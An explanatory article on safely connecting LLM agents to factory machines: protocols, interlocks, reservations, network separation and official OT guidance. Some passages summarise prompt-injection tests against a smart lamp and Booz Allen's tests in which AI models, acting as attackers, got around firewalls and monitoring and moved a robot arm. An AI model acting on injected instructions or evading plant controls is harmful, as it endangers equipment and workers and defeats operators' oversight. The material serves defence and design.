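*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (Köhle, Anicic and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on a simulation of a real demonstration line. Six modules around a hexagonal conveyor place up to five wooden blocks on a plate, inspect the result, and either deliver it or take it apart if it is faulty. Each module has an OPC UA server for its skills and an MCP server that turns those skills into tools.

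The group compared three ways to organise the agents. An orchestrator can give orders to one agent per module, the module agents can message each other directly, or a single agent can control everything. All agents used Gemma 4, an open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics card. Each arrangement attempted each of nine tasks ten times.

| Task | Orchestrator | Direct messages | Single agent |
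|---|---|---|---|
| Five standard orders | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two orders at once | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One assembly module has only defective blocks | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| An assembly module reports inserting blocks but doesn't | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| The conveyor reports moving a plate but doesn't | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Average of all nine tasks | 87% | 93% | 93% |

When one module had only defective blocks, the orchestrator usually kept sending the plate back and forth between assembly and inspection without trying the other assembly module. These failed runs averaged about 17 minutes. The orchestrator did best with the broken conveyor because it had an overview of all the routes and could send plates the other way round. Ten runs per task are too few to rank the arrangements precisely, but a difference as large as that between 20% and 100% is unlikely to be chance.

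The agents could detect the false reports because they received an up-to-date list of every plate's location. The simulation always has this information. In a real factory, a list built from the machines' own reports would probably contain the same error, so the plant would need separate sensors.

The software also hid any tool that made no physical sense at that moment, such as "Inspect" with no plate in the module. This keeps the agents from making useless calls, but another program can still call the module's OPC UA server directly, so the module's controller also has to reject calls that make no physical sense.

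Köhle and colleagues also suggest a more cautious use, in which the agents work out a production program in simulation and an engineer approves it before it runs on real machines.

### Experiments on real equipment

Two groups had already connected language models to real machines in 2025. One of them, Vieira da Silva and colleagues, offered a drilling station and a mobile robot as MCP tools. Each function could check its own arguments, for example by rejecting a drill wider than 50 mm, but it couldn't check a rule that involved other functions, such as a rule that it "may only be used after" another step. The group wrote such rules as text and relied on the model to follow them.

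*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (Hofmann, Piechulek and colleagues, 2025) tested five models that had general tools for reading and changing values in a Siemens PLC. Each model received 50 typed commands, such as "Raise motorspeed by 30". The three GPT-5 models carried out 96% to 98% correctly, and the two open-weight models carried out 90%.

Nine of the errors came from wrong tool arguments, mostly a missing minus sign. For example, GPT-5 was told to reduce the motor speed by 10 but increased it by 10. In three other cases, a model ran a tool twice, so an increase of 20 became 40. Both mistakes produce valid numbers, so a data type check would accept them. A maximum speed set in the controller would limit the damage, though it wouldn't correct the mistakes.

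The group later connected a model to a real spray-coating machine with a robot arm. The machine publishes the minimum and maximum of each setting. This helps a model that checks them, but the limits are only reliable if the controller also rejects values outside them.

### How the Device Context Protocol works

Yang (2026), in *Device Context Protocol*, proposes a standard way to declare such limits. The protocol, DCP for short, is for cheap microcontrollers that have too little memory to run an MCP server. The developer of a device writes a manifest, a file that lists its functions. The manifest for a small conveyor might contain this entry, with invented names:

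```yaml
- name: move_belt
  params:
    speed: { type: float, unit: percent, range: [0, 40] }
    time:  { type: duration, unit: ms, range: [0, 5000] }
  capability: belt.move
  idempotent: false
  dry_run: true
```

One call can run the belt at up to 40% of full speed for up to five seconds. The caller needs the permission "belt.move". The "idempotent" line means that repeating the call moves the belt again, so software shouldn't automatically retry it after a lost connection.

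A command then goes through these steps:

1. An administrator issues a signed token that lists the session's permissions and expires after a set time.
2. The agent calls "move_belt" through MCP. A program on the host computer, called the Bridge, verifies the token.
3. The Bridge compares the arguments with the manifest and refuses a wrong type, a value out of range or an unknown function.
4. If the function supports a dry run, the agent can first ask the device to predict the result without moving.
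5. The Bridge sends the device a short message, typically under 50 bytes. The device runs the function or returns an error such as "busy".

Nearly all of these checks happen on the host computer. The project's page, *DCP* (2026), sums up the design as "Devices trust the Bridge." The *Device Context Protocol* specification lets developers enforce ranges and permissions at the Bridge, the device or both.

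A device can also verify a signature on each message, which blocks messages from anyone on a shared cable who lacks the secret key. But the Bridge signs with that same key, so an attacker who controls the host can sign a command for 100% speed. DCP's limits therefore hold on a compromised host only if the developer also programs them into the device.

### What the lamp experiment measured

Yang tested the Bridge with a smart lamp that had three functions: setting the brightness, setting a text label and rebooting. Five language models answered 60 adversarial prompts, three times each, and produced 675 tool calls. Yang then counted how many of these calls each protocol's checks would block before they reached the lamp.

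DCP and plain MCP differed most clearly in permissions. The models tried to reboot the lamp 138 times in the permission tests, and DCP refused every attempt while MCP refused none. DCP also refused 125 of 160 calls (78%) that came from prompt injections, while MCP refused two. The 35 calls that DCP allowed all put the attacker's text into the lamp's label.

Range checks contributed less. They refused only 11% of the calls in the out-of-range tests, because the models had usually corrected the number before making the call, for example by sending 100 when the prompt called for 200.

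The comparison probably overstates DCP's advantage somewhat. MCP schemas can also limit numbers and text, so a carefully written MCP server might have refused more of the injected labels. A well-specified interface in OpenAPI, a common format for describing web services, matched DCP's results. Yang also added DCP's limits on text after an early run showed the need for them, so the experiment influenced the design it was testing.

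The experiment also did not cover permitted calls that cause harm. A DCP token does not limit how often an agent uses a permission, so an agent with "belt.move" can start the conveyor repeatedly. The protocol cannot coordinate a command across several devices.

### Why put limits in the machine?

A limit in the machine's own control system still applies even when an attacker controls the agent, its computer and the MCP server. It also applies to a rushed operator or a faulty script, so the plant doesn't need a separate copy of the limit for every caller.

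*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real machine that works this way. The machine coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick, following recipes written by an agent. Its control software gives each access key one of three levels (reading, running recipes or commanding devices directly) and checks that level again at every command. The agent's commands also pass through the same interlocks as commands from the operator panels.

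These limits protected the equipment but did not check the product. The repeating layers in the agent's first two mirrors were about 20% too thick, even though the recipe had passed every check. Two rounds of measurement and correction reduced the error to 0.79%. The machine also completed a full run on an empty holder because the operator had forgotten to load the glass.

Nobody has deliberately attacked the machine's protections to test them, and Penkov owns the company that sells the control software. The design is still stronger than DCP's on this point, because someone who takes over the agent's computer gets only the access that its key allows.

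*APEXA* (2026) applies the same principle to motors at a synchrotron, a research facility that produces intense X-rays. The control server checks properties such as position, speed and the length of the movement before every motor command. The published tests used a simulated motor controller, so they measured whether the server blocked a command, not how a real motor behaved.

The main objection to relying on the device is that it monitors only its own state. A conveyor's drive can measure the belt's speed, but it can't detect a robot reaching across the belt unless someone connects a sensor. In *LAP*, a proposed protocol for laboratory instruments, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) account for this by having each instrument enforce its own physical limits and a coordinator handle hazards that involve several instruments. They have specified the protocol but not yet built or tested it.

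### Two permitted commands and a collision

Suppose one agent controls a robot arm that picks parts from a conveyor, and another controls the conveyor. The belt moves at 0.3 metres per second, and a crate is 0.9 metres from where the arm reaches down.

| Time | Robot arm | Conveyor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Its agent sends "pick part" | Its agent reads that the arm is parked |
| 1 second | The arm reaches over the belt | The agent is still working out its next step |
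| 2 seconds | The gripper closes on a part | The agent starts the belt for four seconds |
| 5 seconds | The arm is still over the belt | The crate hits the arm |

The crate needs 0.9 ÷ 0.3 = 3 seconds to reach the arm, but the arm would not have left the belt until the 6-second mark. Both agents had valid permissions, the belt was under its speed limit, and the arm stayed within its normal reach. A simulation of either command alone would have shown no problem. The conveyor agent's information was correct when the agent read it, but two seconds old when the belt started.

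### Reserving machines and ordering commands

The robot agent could prevent this by reserving the conveyor before the arm moves. Reserving only the arm isn't enough. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026), for example, describes reservations for individual robots, which stop two operators from steering the same robot but don't stop two machines from entering the same space.

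The OPC Foundation's locking model for OPC UA already has a suitable function. A program calls "InitLock" on an object such as a conveyor, and the server should then reject other programs' writes and method calls to that object, although they can normally still read its values. The server also refuses the lock if the conveyor is already doing something that the lock would prevent. If both agents sometimes need both machines, they should always lock the conveyor first, so that they don't each hold one machine while waiting for the other.

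The lock expires after a period without activity, so a crashed agent can't block the conveyor forever. But expiry can cause an accident. If the robot agent crashes while the arm is over the belt, its lock expires, and the conveyor agent can then acquire a valid lock and start the belt. Expiry shows only that the holder stopped renewing the lock, so a sensor should confirm that the space is empty before anyone uses the conveyor again.

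An agent that has stopped working properly may also keep the OPC UA lock for as long as its connection stays open, because the lock renews itself while its holder subscribes to the conveyor's data. An administrator can break the lock, but should first check what the machine is doing.

Another problem is that a command from the robot agent can be delayed in the network and arrive after the conveyor agent has taken over. In Zhu and colleagues' design, every new reservation gets a higher number, and the instrument rejects commands that carry an old one. An emergency stop works regardless of reservations, because a lock should never keep anyone from halting a machine.

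This works only if every command passes through the reservation check, a condition *LeaseGuard* (2026) also states for its own reservation system. A start button wired directly to the conveyor's motor would bypass the check.

A coordinator can instead decide the order of commands. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) describes a coordinator that keeps only the highest-priority action when several need the same resource and removes actions whose preconditions aren't met. For the conveyor, one precondition would be that the arm is clear of the belt.

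The coordinator has to wait for the movement to finish, not just for the call to return. On Penkov and colleagues' machine, a command returns as soon as the control software accepts it. If the robot works the same way, "pick part" could return in a fraction of a second while the arm takes six seconds to finish. The collision would then still happen even if the two commands were sent in the right order.

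Waiting for locks causes delays, especially with slow language models. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that an agent holding its locks for a whole task blocks every other agent that needs the same resources. The robot agent should therefore finish planning first and reserve the conveyor only for the few seconds the arm is moving.

### The interlock as the last protection

An interlock prevents the collision even if the agents, the reservations and the coordinator all fail. In the conveyor's controller, it could be a single line:

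```
BeltRun := StartRequest AND ArmClear;
```

A sensor sets "ArmClear". The controller evaluates the line in every cycle, so the belt can't start while the arm is in the way, and it stops if the arm enters later. If the belt needs half a second to stop, the sensor has to detect the arm at least half a second before it reaches the belt. The signal should mean "clear" only while the sensor confirms it, so a broken wire also stops the belt.

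In this simple version, if the start request stays on while the arm blocks the belt, the conveyor will start by itself as soon as the arm leaves, perhaps while a technician is reaching in. To prevent this, the controller should discard the blocked request and require a new one.

The agent must also detect when the interlock blocks a command. On Penkov and colleagues' machine, these refusals appear only in the event log, so an agent that checks only the reply to its call would treat the blocked command as successful. The agent should read the belt's actual state after each command.

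If an agent can rewrite the controller's program, it can delete the interlock. *PLCBench* (2026) found little separation between reading data and changing the process on deliberately writable laboratory controllers. It recommends that independent safety mechanisms for serious hazards not rely on the same writable interface. For the conveyor, that could mean a separate safety relay that cuts the motor's power when the arm is over the belt.

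An interlock covers only the hazards that engineers foresaw, and a dirty sensor can stop production unnecessarily. The interlock is still the best last protection here because it reacts to the arm's current position, while the agents, tokens and reservations rely on earlier information.

### Old equipment that obeys anyone

Many older machines use communication protocols without authentication, so their controllers treat a command from a stranger's laptop like one from the control room. In February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers can use this to "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit", as MeriTalk reported.

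*Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (Sain, Rosenstatter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Modbus, one of the most common industrial protocols. A version with encryption and authentication appeared only in 2018, and few plants use it. Industrial machines stay in use for so long that many plants will have equipment without these protections for years to come.

A plant can put a gateway in front of the old devices. Sain and colleagues built one called SigmaServer, which reads the devices through their insecure protocols and presents each as a separate, secure OPC UA server. A client needs a certificate or a password to connect. In the group's tests, the gateway added little delay, and the total delay stayed below 2.6 milliseconds.

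SigmaServer currently only reads from the devices. That suits an agent that monitors machines, and a misled agent can't use this route to change anything. For an agent that has to send commands, a gateway would also need to check each function and value, as DCP's Bridge does.

However, the old device still accepts commands from anyone who reaches it from behind the gateway. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* notes that such a gateway doesn't protect communication beyond the part of the network it covers. An attacker who plugs a laptop into the machine's network can send commands without a password. An agent could do the same if its computer has a second connection to that network, perhaps one an engineer added for maintenance. The old devices therefore need their own network with the gateway as the only way in, and the plant has to control physical access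 to that network's sockets and cables.

Attackers with access to a controller can disrupt a plant's operations, as happened at US water utilities this summer. In July, CISA (2026) reported that attackers had reached PLCs exposed to the internet and changed the PLCs' passwords to lock out the operators. WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* (2026) adds that some utilities had to issue boil-water notices or run their equipment by hand.

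New devices can have the same weakness. Zephyr Project's *MCP Server* documents an experimental library that lets a small networked device offer tools to agents directly, but the library doesn't yet include authorization. Unless the developer adds a check, any agent that can reach the device over the network could call its tools.

If the conveyor is an old Modbus machine, a gateway can keep unauthorised agents from starting it through the normal route. The gateway can't stop someone who is already on the machine's network, so the plant has to rely on the safety relay, which cuts the motor's power whenever the arm is over the belt, regardless of who sent the command.

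## Official guidance on AI in operational technology

A gateway or safety relay protects one machine, but the plant's owner must also decide where on the network an agent runs, what data it receives, and whether it may send commands. The main official advice on these questions is CISA's voluntary *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand published on 3 December 2025.

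The six-agency guide to AI agents from May 2026 covers IT environments, as Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity agencies issue new guidance for adopting agentic AI* reports, so the December document fits a plant better. It has four principles:

| Principle | What the agencies ask of a plant's owner |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Learn how it fails, train staff, and keep their manual skills |
| Consider AI use in OT | Check whether a simpler tool would do, protect plant data, and question suppliers |
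| Establish governance and assurance | Assign responsibilities, test before use, and include AI in existing security checks |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Monitor the AI, involve people in decisions, and prepare to run without it |

The second principle could rule out some agents from the start. An owner comparing options for the two small heaters, for example, would probably have chosen the more accurate PID controller. The agencies also want suppliers to disclose where their AI models run and to let operators turn AI features off.

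The guidance's most direct statement about language models is that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because they can be unreliable and invent false information. They can still do other work in a plant, but it can be hard to tell which decisions concern safety. For example, raising a paint oven from 150 to 155 °C is routine while the exhaust fan is running but dangerous while it's off. An agent allowed to change the temperature therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as an interlock, for when the fan is off.

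### Where an agent sits in the plant network

The agencies describe plant networks with the Purdue Model, which sorts equipment into levels by how close it is to the physical process.

| Level | What runs there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business networks and office software | Language models and agents that improve work processes |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as production management and data archives | Predicting maintenance and advising operators |
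| 2 | SCADA systems and operator screens | Detecting early signs of equipment faults |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect local anomalies |
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None, but they supply the data |

According to CISA and its partners, levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, which forecast a number or flag an unusual reading. Language models are typically used at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This describes common practice and doesn't prohibit agents at lower levels.

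It's safer to classify an agent by the lowest level it can change than by the level of the computer it runs on. An agent on an office server at level 4 can change an oven's set point if it has a network route to the SCADA system and a key that the system accepts. An agent that edits PLC programs affects level 1 once someone loads an edited program.

### Sending data out without letting the agent in

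The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI system has no persistent inbound access to the OT network. If data has to reach the business network, they recommend one-way transfers through a storage area that the plant audits.

A push design, in which the plant sends data out, is stricter than giving the agent read-only tools. When an agent reads an oven's temperature through an MCP server on the plant's SCADA system, its request travels into the plant, so the firewall needs an opening for it. An attacker who takes over the agent's computer can then try to use that opening for something else. In a push design, the plant might copy the oven's temperatures to an office database every ten seconds, and the agent would query only the database.

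The plant can enforce the direction with a data diode, whose hardware lets data through only one way. An agent on the outside then can't write to the oven, even if it has an administrator's password. However, the agent's readings are slightly old, and it can't request measurements that the plant doesn't already export.

Attackers can use a central collection of exported plant data to plan a more damaging attack. The agencies prioritise protecting engineering data, such as network diagrams and control logic, which stays valuable for years. An agent that analyses oven temperatures doesn't need the plant's wiring diagrams.

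### Writing, testing and falling back

For agents that do act on the plant, CISA and its partners advise owners to "limit active control" by AI when no human is in the loop. They cite safety and the possibility that an AI system may respond too slowly for the process it controls. They also warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them.

A person's role depends on what the AI does. If it only makes recommendations, the plant can send these through its existing process for approving changes, which suits an agent that drafts a PLC program. If the AI updates the control logic itself, the agencies recommend points at which a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the machine's state could trigger the intervention.

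The agencies also want logs to show an AI identity distinct from ordinary user and machine accounts. An agent running under an engineer's Windows account would not meet this recommendation.

Testing should start on equipment built for the purpose. Simple simulations are good enough at first because they allow quick changes. More realistic tests follow, some with real control hardware, before the system moves to the live plant for further testing. The agencies don't specify how many tests an agent has to pass or how serious an error has to be to stop its approval, so each owner has to set those limits.

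Every process that uses AI also needs a way back to conventional automation or manual control. The owner should decide in advance what level of poor performance triggers the switch and include AI failures in the plant's emergency plans. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA added ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*).

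Manual control is a useful fallback only if operators can still do it. The agencies warn that operators who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. A plant that hasn't run its oven by hand for two years probably shouldn't count on doing so in an emergency, so operators need regular practice.

### What the zero-trust guide means for an agent's account

Zero trust is a security approach in which no user or device gets access merely because it is inside the network. The system checks the identity and circumstances behind each access request, and its designers assume that an attacker has already got in. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published with four other US departments and agencies on 29 April, applies the approach to industrial plants.

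The guide doesn't discuss AI agents or set separate rules for machine identities. Its account rules still have consequences for agents, and the right-hand column of this table lists the inferred consequences.

| Rule in the guide | Likely consequence for an agent |
|---|---|
| Don't connect the office and OT identity systems directly | The agent's office account doesn't work in the plant, so it needs a separate OT identity |
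| Treat any account that could compromise safety as privileged | An account that can change a set point gets strict controls, even if the agent rarely uses it |
| Grant privileged access only when needed and for a limited time, where this is safe | The agent gets access for one task, and the access then expires |
| Require a second form of authentication for logic changes in critical systems | A person has to take part, because an agent that holds both factors defeats the purpose |
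| Set read and write permissions for individual data points | The agent may read every temperature but write only one set point |

The rule about logic changes could have the largest effect. According to the guide, physical access is a common second factor in plants. If the PLC's key switch is that factor, an agent can't load a new program by itself, even if it has the passwords.

Many old controllers can't support these rules, so CISA recommends protection around the device, such as network separation and a jump host, which is a hardened computer that all remote users must connect through. CISA also accepts that operators may share a privileged account in some plants. An agent should have its own account even in those plants.

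Access rules must not block people in an emergency, so the guide requires short-lived, strictly audited emergency accounts. A plant should prevent agents from using these accounts, since a misled agent could easily mistake an ordinary alarm for an emergency.

### The Digital Twin Consortium's ten laws

The Digital Twin Consortium, an industry group with over 200 members, published a more detailed set of requirements in February 2026. *The Industrial AI Agent Manifesto* (Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, 2026) calls them laws, but they have no legal force.

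| Law | Requirement in plain words |
|---|---|
| 1 | The same plant state always leads to the same validated action |
| 2 | The agent respects equipment limits and the physics of the process |
| 3 | Written rules outrank the AI model's output |
| 4 | Agents request actions, and separate software carries them out |
| 5 | People can stop or override the agent, and control falls back in steps |
| 6 | Agents work through semantic models, not raw protocols |
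| 7 | Records explain what the agent did and why |
| 8 | More autonomy requires more safety structure |
| 9 | Safety comes first when agents' goals conflict |
| 10 | Anything the agent learns needs testing and approval before use |

The lead author, Pieter van Schalkwyk, works for XMPro, a vendor of such systems. The manifesto encourages buyers to demand evidence for all ten laws, and its comparison of product types gives general AI platforms a cross for most of them. A disclaimer in van Schalkwyk and Whiteley's *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* says the opinions are the authors' own. The laws can still be sensible, but buyers should know that a vendor helped write them.

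The sixth law concerns how equipment is represented to the agent. In a raw protocol such as Modbus, an oven's set point might be the number 1500 in register 12. The agent would have to know that this means 150.0 °C, and writing to register 13 by mistake could change a fan speed instead. A semantic model gives the agent an object called "oven 2" with a temperature in degrees and a permitted range, and the digital twin translates the agent's requests into the protocol. Software can then check each request before it reaches the machine, as long as the model's labels and units are correct.

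The manifesto is inconsistent on this point. Under the same law, the top tier of its integration framework is "direct protocol implementation in agent runtime". Perhaps the language model is meant to see only the semantic model while the software around it uses the protocol. But the agent's runtime would still need a network route to the controllers, and an attacker who took over the runtime could bypass the semantic model. A buyer should check which computer sends the protocol messages and whether the agent's code can reach it.

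**Fallback in steps.** The December principles call for a return to conventional or manual control, and the fifth law divides the return into five stages. For the paint oven, they could look like this:

1. The agent adjusts the temperature within its limits.
2. The agent has less freedom, and an operator oversees it more closely.
3. Fixed rules control the temperature without the agent.
4. An operator sets the temperature by hand, with advice from the agent.
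5. The operator works without the agent.

Stages let the plant respond less drastically to a slow network connection than to a suspected attack. They also reduce the danger of a sudden stop, which can leave equipment in an unsafe state. The order doesn't suit every failure, though. If someone has planted false instructions in the alarm text, stage 4 brings back advice from an agent that may still be following them. The plant should then keep the agent off at every later stage.

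Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley want PLCs and safety systems, not language models, to handle emergencies that need a response in under a second.

The manifesto also sets a minimum test period of 15 days of continuous autonomous operation on site. A test of this length can miss rare errors. If an agent makes a dangerous error once every 30 days on average, at random times, the chance that it makes none in 15 days is e^(−15/30), or about 61%, so it would probably pass.

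The claim that safety is "structurally guaranteed" is too strong, because written rules block only the actions they describe. The cold-plate software, for example, had no check for channel width.

### Should agents only read and advise?

The two documents differ most on whether agents should change anything in a plant. The December principles lean towards agents that read exported data and advise people, but allow active control with safeguards. The manifesto presents advice as an early stage and sets out a path to agents that run parts of the plant.

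Read-only access removes the most dangerous route, the path for commands, so a hallucination, a planted instruction or a stolen key can't move a valve directly. The owner also doesn't have to predict every harmful command. This is a strong argument where a mistake would be irreversible, and many plants could get most of the benefit from an agent that finds faults and explains alarms.

But a read-only agent can still cause harm through the people who rely on it. The agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to unnecessary shutdowns. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 readings a day, two of which show real faults. It detects both but also raises a false alarm for 2% of the other 998, which is about 20 alarms. Only 2 of the 22 alarms are real, so operators will probably start ignoring them.

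Supporters of limited write access argue that the plant can enforce boundaries the agent can't change. In the manifesto's version, the agent acts freely in a green zone, acts and notifies a person in a yellow zone, and must hand over the decision in a red zone. Conventional safety systems take control outside the safe operating range.

For the oven, green could mean changes of up to 2 °C with the fan running, yellow could mean larger changes up to 165 °C, and red could mean anything unusual. Ordinary software should determine the zone from measurements, because an agent that has misunderstood the situation may also choose the wrong zone. The yellow zone offers limited protection, because a notification gives a person time to correct a slowly rising temperature but comes too late if the agent has already drained a tank into the sewer.

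The manifesto would let an agent advance in stages as it proves itself, but the agent could meet some of the criteria simply because operators had stopped checking its work. The manifesto counts the advisory stage as a success if operators accept more than 60% of recommendations, and the final stage if people intervene less than 5% of the time. It would be better to measure how often the recommendations were right, including the ones that operators rejected.

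Letting an agent make limited changes to a plant's controls seems reasonable when the plant can reverse the action in time and a controller enforces the limit independently. A small change in oven temperature may qualify. For actions that fail either condition, the agent should only advise. Allowing writes also means giving up the data diode for that connection, so the benefit should justify opening a new route into the plant.

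### Can a person approve every action?

Human approval looks like a compromise, because the agent prepares the command and a person decides whether to send it. The May guide for AI agents still requires such approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*. Approval works only if the person has enough time to judge each request.

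If agents make n requests per hour and each takes m minutes to check, the operator needs n × m minutes per hour. Ten agents that each request a change every ten minutes make 60 requests per hour. At one minute each, checking them would take the whole hour. An operator who can spare 15 minutes can check 15 requests, so the other 45 have to wait or go through without a proper check.

Operators may have little time to spare. Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley write that operators now face more than 1,000 alarms a day, compared with 60 to 100 in the past. A thousand alarms a day averages one every 86 seconds, and agents' requests for approval would add to that workload.

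Approval can also be too slow even when there's only one request. *Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight*, by the US consulting and technology company Booz Allen, reports that a traditional security team took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to an incident commander's approval. A simulated AI attacker had taken full control of the network domain in six minutes. Booz Allen did this research for a product it sells, and the test concerned a security team, not plant operators. It still shows that a chain of approvals can take longer than the event it is supposed to control.

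A plant can partly address this by requiring approval to start an action, such as filling a tank, but not to stop it or return to a preset safe state.

Letting the agent make small changes without approval, as with the oven's 2 °C limit, also reduces the number of requests. To check whether operators are still paying attention, the plant can occasionally include a harmless but obviously wrong proposal, block it from reaching the machine, and count how often someone rejects it.

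### Booz Allen's tests of network separation

Much of the official advice depends on keeping the plant's network apart from the office network. The April guide calls this separation one of the most effective controls in OT but warns that it "alone is not foolproof", because people misconfigure networks or write rules that allow too much.

In October, Booz Allen tested AI models as attackers in an isolated laboratory in Virginia that imitated a factory, with hundreds of IT and OT devices, real controllers, a SCADA system and a robot arm in layered network zones. The models received the network boundaries but no engineering documents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that they achieved all eight objectives and, in the last test, took control of the arm and moved it. The rules required them to wait for a person's consent before any physical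 action.

In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the network's perimeter to the control network. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) also reports this figure. If the plant took 45 minutes to respond, the figure from Booz Allen's other research, the attacker would have almost half an hour in the control network before anyone approved a countermeasure.

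Firewalls, network zones and monitoring software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, though the models often found a way around them. These defenses are therefore most valuable when an alarm triggers an automatic response, such as cutting the connection between the office and the plant. Engineers have to confirm beforehand that the process can run safely without that connection.

The shared SCADA gateway was a particular weakness because it had live connections to fourteen devices in two production areas, including every PLC the model had identified. Access to the gateway gave access to all of them. A plant that connects an agent to such a gateway should limit what the gateway itself can change. At the equipment level, one controller initially rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a remote motor start in one run.

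These results are good evidence that an owner shouldn't rely on network layers alone to stop a capable agent that an attacker controls. They don't show that an agent installed to save energy would try to break into a controller, because the models had instructions to attack. Booz Allen, which sells defences against such attacks, designed both the laboratory and the objectives. Eight successes in one laboratory also can't be used to estimate a success rate for real plants.

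*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, a CISA alert dated 30 November 2026, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents against US government bodies and critical infrastructure. Agents let attackers work faster and against more targets, but the methods haven't changed, so familiar precautions such as least privilege and fewer internet connections still help.

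Many plants haven't taken these precautions. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that attacks this year affected hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices were wrongly connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from other parts of the network. In October, an industry coalition urged CISA to make basic OT protections mandatory for federal agencies. The proposal covers only equipment those agencies own, so a private factory would still decide for itself what an agent can access.
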